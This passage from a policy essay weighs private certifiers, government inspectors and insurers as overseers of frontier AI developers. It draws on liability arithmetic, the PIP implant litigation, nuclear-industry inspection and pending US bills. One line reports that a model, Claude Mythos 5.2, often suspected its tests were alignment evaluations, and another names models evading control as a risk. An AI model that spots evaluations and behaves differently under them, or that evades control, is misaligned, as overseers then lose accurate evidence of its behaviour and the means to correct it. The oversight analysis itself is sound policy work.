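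The argument for immunity is that sensible firms would not do the work without it. An IVO that earns $40 million a year from a client could never pay the damages from a pandemic, and insurers have no record of past losses to price the risk from. Ball recalls that in the 1980s, uncertainty about liability made insurance unaffordable, and sometimes unavailable, for makers of vaccines and aircraft, among others. Established firms would probably refuse the work first because they have more money to lose, leaving it to small firms with few assets.

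The case against immunity is that it removes a penalty for carelessness. An IVO that skips a week of tests saves money immediately. Without liability, it mainly risks its licence and reputation, and that risk is small unless somebody discovers the omission.

Where a law gives certifiers no immunity, ordinary liability rules apply, and victims can't always recover damages under them. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeals court let a woman sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* after she slipped in shoes that carried the magazine's seal of approval. Courts have been more reluctant when the loss is only financial. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to let a lender sue a borrower's auditors for negligence, partly because auditors could then owe unlimited amounts to people they had never heard of. Neither SB 813 nor Connecticut's pilot gives IVOs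 immunity, so someone injured by an AI model could at least try a claim like Hanberry's in those states.

### A $50 million certifier and a $1 billion loss

Making certifiers pay for everything wouldn't deter them as much as one might expect, because a company can't lose more than it has.

Suppose an IVO has $50 million, and its client's model could cause a disaster that costs $1 billion. As in the earlier example, the yearly chance of a disaster is 0.1% if the IVO is careful and 1% if it is lax. Careful work costs an extra $3 million a year but reduces expected losses by 0.9% of $1 billion, or $9 million a year, so it's well worth doing.

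The IVO sees the choice differently, even if the law makes it liable for the whole loss. Being lax adds this much to its expected costs each year:

(added chance of a disaster) × (the loss or the IVO's assets, whichever is smaller)

That is 0.9% of $50 million, or $450,000. The IVO saves $3 million by being lax, so the threat of a lawsuit won't deter it. "Full" liability gives it only 5% of the incentive it should have, or 0.5% if the disaster cost $10 billion. The IVO's owners could weaken the incentive further by regularly taking the profits out of the company.

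Losing its licence may deter the IVO more than liability does. If the licence represents $300 million of future profit, and the overseer would certainly revoke it after a disaster, being lax costs the IVO another $2.7 million a year on average. Liability brings the total to $3.15 million, just above the $3 million the IVO saves by being lax. Immunity would remove the liability, making it more profitable to be lax. But if careful work cost $2 million or $4 million instead, immunity wouldn't change the IVO's decision.

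Unlimited liability would therefore achieve little, as supporters of immunity argue, but that doesn't mean liability should be zero. Congress could make an IVO liable for negligence up to a fixed amount, such as $50 million, and require it to hold that much in money or insurance. An insurer could cover a known maximum much more easily than an unlimited loss, and some victims would receive some compensation.

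A fine for bad work would be better still because it wouldn't depend on a disaster happening first. If back-checks had a 30% chance each year of exposing a lax IVO, a fine of $11 million would cost it $3.3 million a year on average, more than it would save by being lax. An IVO with $50 million could afford the fine.

### The PIP breast implants

The long dispute over French breast implants shows what can happen when a certifier has no immunity. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made the implants, and the German company TÜV Rheinland was its certifier. TÜV Rheinland is separate from TÜV SÜD, which certified the Brumadinho dam.

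TÜV Rheinland assessed PIP's quality system and implant design documents. It visited the factory eight times between November 1998 and November 2008, always with advance notice. It never inspected PIP's business records or ordered a check of the implants themselves.

The approved design used a medical-grade silicone gel. PIP filled most of its implants with a cheaper gel that it made from industrial silicone, and staff hid the evidence before the certifier's visits. In March 2010, inspectors from the French medicines regulator discovered the fraud and stopped sales. By then, roughly 300,000 women around the world had PIP implants. A European scientific committee later found that the implants ruptured more often than others, though it found no evidence that they caused cancer. Many women had their implants removed.

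PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, received a four-year prison sentence for fraud in 2013. PIP had gone into liquidation in 2010 and couldn't compensate the women, so many of them sued TÜV Rheinland, which still had money. TÜV Rheinland argued that it had done what the law required and that PIP had deceived it too.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had received PIP implants in 2008, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017) that a certifier had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But a certifier with evidence that a device might not meet the requirements had to take all the steps necessary to do its job. The court left each country's law to decide when a certifier owed patients compensation.

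Germany's highest civil court then rejected Schmitt's claim because she hadn't shown that TÜV Rheinland had any such evidence. But in 2020 the same court held that a certifier could be liable to patients if it broke its duties. A health insurer had brought that case over the cost of removing implants, and the court sent it back to a lower court.

French courts disagreed with each other for years:

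| Date | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | Toulon Commercial Court | TÜV Rheinland was liable and had to make interim payments of €3,000 to each of more than 1,600 women |
| July 2015 | Aix-en-Provence Court of Appeal | It had met its obligations and was not liable |
| January 2017 | Toulon Commercial Court | In a separate case, it had to pay 20,000 women €3,000 each, or €60 million in total |
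| October 2018 | Court of Cassation, France's highest civil court | The 2015 decision was wrong, and another court had to hear the case again |
| May 2021 | Paris Court of Appeal | TÜV Rheinland had been negligent |

The Paris judgment came 11 years after the fraud became public. It did not settle how much each woman should receive, and arguments over individual claims continued. Liability this slow can compensate some victims, but it's a weak deterrent for a manager who expects to change jobs within five years.

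Much of the dispute was about what should have made the certifier suspicious. The women's lawyers argued that PIP's records would have shown it bought far too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold. TÜV Rheinland could reply that the rules didn't require it to check them. EU rules now require unannounced visits, so a certifier that skipped them would find that defence much harder to use.

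An IVO could rely on a similar defence under the FRONTIER Act. If it followed its legal duties and the Under Secretary's rules, a court could not find wilful misconduct, even if those rules omitted an obvious check. The Under Secretary could reduce this problem by requiring every IVO to make certain checks even without cause for suspicion, such as comparing the model it tested with the one customers use.

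But stricter rules alone wouldn't have helped women with PIP implants. If a clause like section 5(q) had protected TÜV Rheinland from liability, they would have received no compensation from the finding of negligence in Paris.

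## Would government inspectors or insurers do better?

An IVO can lose a client by being strict, and under the FRONTIER Act it owes victims almost nothing if it is careless. Lawmakers could give the job to someone in a different position. Government inspectors have no clients to lose, and an insurer that covers a developer has to pay when it misjudges the risk. On five points that matter for frontier AI, the three compare roughly as follows:

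| | IVO under the FRONTIER Act | Government inspectors | Insurers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence from developers | Weak, since the developer chooses and pays | Strong, except where staff hope for jobs in the industry | Fairly strong, since mistakes cost them money, but they also compete for clients |
| Expertise | Can pay market salaries | Lower pay, but access to classified intelligence | Little so far |
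| Access | A legal right | Mostly by consent in 2026 | Whatever a developer must show to get cover |
| Speed | A report at least every six months | Depends on how many staff they have | Usually yearly renewals, once a market exists |
| Exposure to political pressure | Through the licence | Direct | Low, unless the government shares the losses |

### What government testers do in 2026

Britain's AI Security Institute started in 2023 with £100 million and has hired more than 100 technical staff. They test models for dangerous abilities, often before release, and try to break their safeguards. They ran the tests that Claude Mythos 5.2 often suspected were alignment evaluations. But the institute doesn't certify models, can't stop a release, and depends on developers for access.

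The American centre, CAISI, is part of the Commerce Department and also works by agreement. Khan notes that developers already let it evaluate models before release. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a second voluntary programme, which the White House announced this summer. The National Security Agency leads the programme and tests how well models can attack computer systems.

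CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence.

The administration also wants private auditors. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have each agreed to hire one by 31 December. The pledge is voluntary and sets no date for the auditors to finish, so a company could keep it by signing a contract on the last day.

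### The MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and Amodei's plan

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Licensed IVOs would still do the testing, but a developer would also need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

The MONITOR Act differs from the FRONTIER Act mainly in what happens when nobody is sure a model is safe. The July text of the FRONTIER Act lets the developer release the model unless the Secretary of Commerce finds an imminent risk, while the MONITOR Act keeps it off the market until someone approves it. Requiring approval is safer if the agency has enough staff. If it doesn't, a two-month queue would cost a developer $1 billion on a model that earns $500 million a month, and the agency could expect heavy pressure from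 Congress.

The SAFE AI Act would involve the government more directly. It would establish civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models, and would leave states free to pass stronger laws, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before employees used them as well as before release, according to Hashim and colleagues. Schiff had praised a similar idea in September, calling for "truly independent monitors" within AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026).

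Inspectors who work on site every day see things that a visitor misses, such as a test that staff quietly repeated until it passed. They can also get too friendly with the people they inspect. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which keeps at least two resident inspectors at every American nuclear plant, moves them after seven years at most.

The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities, and require humans to keep meaningful oversight of the work. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research, whereas no certifier could.

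Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect after 18 months. If METR is right about how much Anthropic has sped up, Anthropic would make as much progress in that time as it would have made in three years at its earlier rate. The emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, so for more than a year the Secretary would have the power to halt a model but no resident evaluators, who might know whether a halt was warranted.

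Dario Amodei's plan, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), combines mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories. Amodei opposes a general pause, but under his plan the government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. In its November assessment, METR took 77 days to answer one question about one developer. The wait is therefore long enough for a useful check only if several teams work at once and already have access on the first day.

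The plan seems to go further than the bill Anthropic was showing Congress a month earlier. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a draft under which the government could block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading control. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result.

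Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that this might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Developers have an interest in rules that suit them, but a rule that slows the developer proposing it is unlikely to serve that interest unless it slows rivals more.

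### Are five developers few enough to inspect directly?

Hadfield and Clark argue for private regulators partly because a government can watch ten regulators more easily than 1,000 companies. But Khan counts roughly five frontier laboratories and thinks that at this scale, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. The government also has resources such as classified intelligence and its own experts on biological and nuclear weapons, which no IVO can buy.

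The cost is manageable. The 150 assessors estimated earlier for six developers would cost $60 million a year, at $400,000 each including overheads. The June draft of the federal bill would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, according to Bullock.

Paying people that much is harder because federal law caps most civil servants' salaries at around $200,000, far less than a developer might offer. Congress could lift the cap for this agency, as it did for bank regulators and the SEC. The British institute's recruitment suggests some good people will accept less money for this work, though it doesn't show that 150 of them would join an American agency.

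Hadfield gives a different reply in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026), arguing that Congress shouldn't just fund CAISI to run the tests because "the tests don’t exist yet". The best independent work comes from small groups such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which depend on whatever access they can negotiate. She again expects a market for IVOs to pay for the missing science. Fortune (2026) similarly predicts that verification will become a field of its own.

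Hadfield's argument is a good one for spending more on research into testing, but a weaker one for private certifiers, because a government can pay private researchers to invent tests and then use those tests itself. Six developers paying $40 million each would create a market of only $240 million a year, and most of that would go on routine assessments. The argument is strongest if certifiers can sell the same tools to thousands of ordinary businesses that use AI.

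Bullock gives a reason to build up federal expertise whichever system Congress chooses. If AI becomes a serious threat to national security, the federal government will probably have to deal with it, and it can't assemble the necessary staff in a few days or months.

The strongest objection to government inspectors is political. On 12 June 2026, the administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from letting foreigners use its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. According to Hadfield, Anthropic denied that the technique behind the order was dangerous, and the government had shown almost none of its evidence. There was no third-party report that a judge or voter could read to help decide who was right.

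Political pressure can also push inspectors toward leniency. Bullock notes that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally been sceptical about AI safety. According to DLA Piper, the June draft would have let the Secretary appoint CAISI's director. A director who wanted to keep the job would have a reason to avoid findings the Secretary disliked. An IVO faces some of this pressure too, since it needs a government licence, but firing one official is much quicker than revoking a licence.

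A single agency that sets the standard, runs the tests and blocks releases would also hold a lot of power over a few companies, and the government is one of their customers. If the agency blocked a model soon after the developer had refused a military contract, outsiders couldn't easily tell whether the decision was about safety or was a punishment. Courts would help only if the agency had to show them its evidence. Part of the industry doesn't trust even licensed private auditors with its secrets. The trade group NetChoice warns in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that audits could put trade secrets at risk.

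### Making the insurer pay for a bad judgement

The AI Frontiers essay that objected to developers hiring their own referees, also published by the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance. This would avoid both letting developers choose their certifier and giving the government direct control. The insurer would examine a developer before deciding whether to cover it and at what price, and would lose its own capital if it was too lenient.

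In the earlier example of a $1 billion disaster, the threat of lawsuits wasn't enough to make an IVO with $50 million spend $3 million a year on careful checks. An insurer that had to pay the whole $1 billion would gain $9 million a year from those checks, so it would do them.

An insurer can also get information that a certifier might not, because it can usually cancel the policy if a developer lies about something important when applying for cover. Victims shouldn't suffer for that lie, so the law would need to make the insurer pay them first and then recover the money from the developer.

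Supporters often mention fire insurance. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* recalls that Benjamin Franklin founded a fire insurer in Philadelphia in 1752 that encouraged people to build in brick. LawAI adds that a fire-resistant house also protects the neighbours, so an insurer covering the whole street gains more from it than the homeowner does. An insurer that covered several AI developers might pay for research into an attack that threatened all of them. The author works for an AI insurance start-up, but the argument is sound where one insurer covers most developers. If six developers each used a different insurer, no insurer would gain much from protecting the other five developers.

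But insurers pay only when their clients are liable. According to Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, victims now have to prove that a developer failed to take a well-established precaution that would have prevented the harm. A new field has few such precautions. If victims could win only one case in ten, the insurer's $9 million a year would shrink to $900,000, and it would skip the checks just as the IVO did. Compulsory insurance therefore needs a stricter liability rule.

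An insurer can be careless even with its own money at stake. Before 2008, a unit of the insurance group AIG collected fees for years by selling protection against losses on mortgage securities. When house prices fell, the unit couldn't pay, and the US government committed about $182 billion to rescue the group. The unit had avoided the usual rules on how much money an insurer must keep in reserve, and a law on AI insurance would have to stop insurers from doing the same.

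### Losses that insurers can't price or pay

A fire insurer learns from thousands of fires, but an insurer of frontier models has no catastrophes to study. By the rule used earlier, ten developer-years without a disaster exclude only yearly rates above 30%. Before expenses and profit, $5 billion of cover should cost $5 million a year if the true rate is 0.1%, $50 million if it is 1%, and $1.5 billion if it is 30%. The clean record is consistent with all three rates, so the insurer would have to choose between them by examining the developer, which would require the same scarce experts as an IVO needs.

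CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) applies the industry's standard nine-criterion test for new risks and finds that generative AI fails three of the criteria outright. Insurers don't know how often losses will occur or how large they could be, and they can't see how their clients use and control the technology. One faulty model could also cause thousands of claims at once, so spreading the risk over many clients wouldn't help much.

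More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed in 2026 to exclude AI from corporate policies, and state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests for such exclusions. AIG and other companies asked to limit their liability for chatbots and AI agents, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, and another insurer called the technology too much of a "black box".

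Most of these exclusions affect ordinary businesses that use AI, but developers can't buy much cover either. The specialist policies that CSIS describes pay at most $25 million to $50 million per client, and OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover in total. If the insurer in the example covered $300 million, it would gain only $2.7 million a year from checks that cost $3 million.

If Congress required insurance that nobody would sell, it would in effect ban frontier development unless the government became the insurer. Some people would welcome a ban, but if Congress wants one, it should vote for it openly. A refusal to insure is still informative, because a certifier with nothing to lose can approve a model that no insurer will cover.

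Private insurance would not be enough to cover the worst disasters. American property and casualty insurers together have roughly $1 trillion of capital, while the pandemic in the earlier example cost $13 trillion. An insurer with $5 billion at stake would bear about 0.04% of that loss.

Investors could supply some of the missing capital. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds, which a regulator could require as a condition of a developer's licence. Investors put money into a separate fund and earn interest from the developer, but lose the money if a defined disaster happens. Because the money is set aside from the start, payment doesn't depend on an insurer's finances. But investors would still need someone to assess how dangerous the developer is.

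Trout (2024) proposes that the government cover the losses private insurers can't bear and charge developers according to their risk. Developers above a certain size would have to join. This solves more of the problem of paying for large losses, but officials would have to set the price, with as little data as an insurer and more pressure from politicians. Trout also accepts that even governments couldn't pay for an existential disaster. The only useful protection against one is prevention, and money can help only by giving someone a reason to prevent it.

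### Inspection and insurance in American nuclear power

The American nuclear industry has operated under private inspection, shared liability and a public regulator for more than 40 years. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The utilities that ran nuclear plants realised that another accident at any one plant might close them all, and in December they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants.

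INPO sends a team to each nuclear plant about every two years. The team usually includes experienced staff from other utilities, who know where a plant is likely to cut corners. INPO grades the plant from 1 to 5, and the chief executives hear each other's results at a private meeting. The industry's mutual insurer for plant damage also considers the grades when it sets premiums. The NRC can read INPO's reports but the public can't. Keeping the reports private makes it easier for staff to be honest with the inspectors, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to judge how good the inspectors are.

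The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 covers harm to the public from nuclear accidents. A large plant must now carry $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country pays up to about $166 million per reactor in yearly instalments, which makes a fund of roughly $16 billion across about 95 reactors. Congress has promised to decide what to do about costs above that. The Act also makes the operator bear the cost of claims even if a supplier was at fault, and victims of a serious accident don't have to prove negligence.

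An operator therefore has a reason to care about safety at plants it doesn't own. But that shared interest has not always been enough to get problems fixed without the regulator's power. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner didn't fix the problems. In March 1987, the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and shut the plant down. INPO then took its complaints to the company's board, and the top executives left.

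A public regulator with its own engineers on site can still go easy on a company. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the reactor's lid, leaving less than half an inch of steel to hold the pressure. Neither INPO nor the NRC's resident inspectors had noticed in time. NRC staff had suspected cracks at the plant and drafted an order to close it by the end of 2001, but the agency let it run until February. The NRC's inspector general later found that concern about the company's costs had strongly influenced that decision.

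AI developers would have trouble copying this arrangement. In 1979, most utilities were local monopolies, so they lost nothing by telling each other how to run a plant safely. AI developers are rivals, and a safety inspection might reveal how a competitor trains its models. Six developers would each owe about $2.7 billion to create a $16 billion fund, and an attack that works on several models could leave most of them facing claims at the same time.

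The American fund is small even for nuclear power. Japan estimated in 2016 that the Fukushima disaster would cost about $190 billion, though that includes dismantling the plant, which the American fund wouldn't pay for. Shared liability could still be useful for AI at a lower level. If each developer had to pay $500 million after any developer's disaster, it would have a good reason to complain about a rival's lax certifier.

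### Mixed designs

The MONITOR Act already combines private testing with public approval. This solves the problem that an IVO cannot stop a dangerous release. But it could increase the pressure on the IVO, because a bad report might keep a product off the market. A developer that risks losing $500 million a month will look harder for a lenient certifier. If Congress wants approval before release, there is a much stronger case for not letting developers choose their certifiers.

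If a public body assigned private testers by lottery and paid them from a common fund, as in the Gujarat experiment, it would remove most of the reward for pleasing a client while keeping private salaries. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* similarly argues for separate funding, because many assessors are small and can easily become dependent on the companies they test. This design would not fix the shortage of experts, and whoever runs the fund could still change the lottery's rules to punish a tester they found troublesome.

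Fathom leaves open whether there should be one IVO or several, and thinks competition suits voluntary schemes better than compulsory ones. A single IVO for catastrophic risks would stop developers from shopping for a lenient certifier, but it would be almost impossible to replace. This design therefore makes sense only if the government keeps enough experts to check the IVO's work.

CSIS would pair licensed IVOs with insurers. The IVO would report on how a developer controls its risks, and the insurer would use the report to price its coverage. If the insurer also chose and paid the IVO, the IVO's customer would lose money when the report was wrong, much like the investors who paid for credit ratings before the 1970s. This would help most with fraud, cyberattacks and other losses of up to a few billion dollars, but would do little about a pandemic that no insurer could pay for.

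The government could take over only the tests where it has an advantage. Its biologists could test whether a model helps with weapons, using classified knowledge that would be dangerous to share with several private firms. IVOs could examine the security of model weights, the company's internal rules and its record of incidents. The government would need far fewer than 150 people, and they would test often enough to keep up their skills. But the most important tests would then be subject to political pressure. One remedy would be to let IVO staff with security clearances see the government's results and tell Congress if they disagreed.
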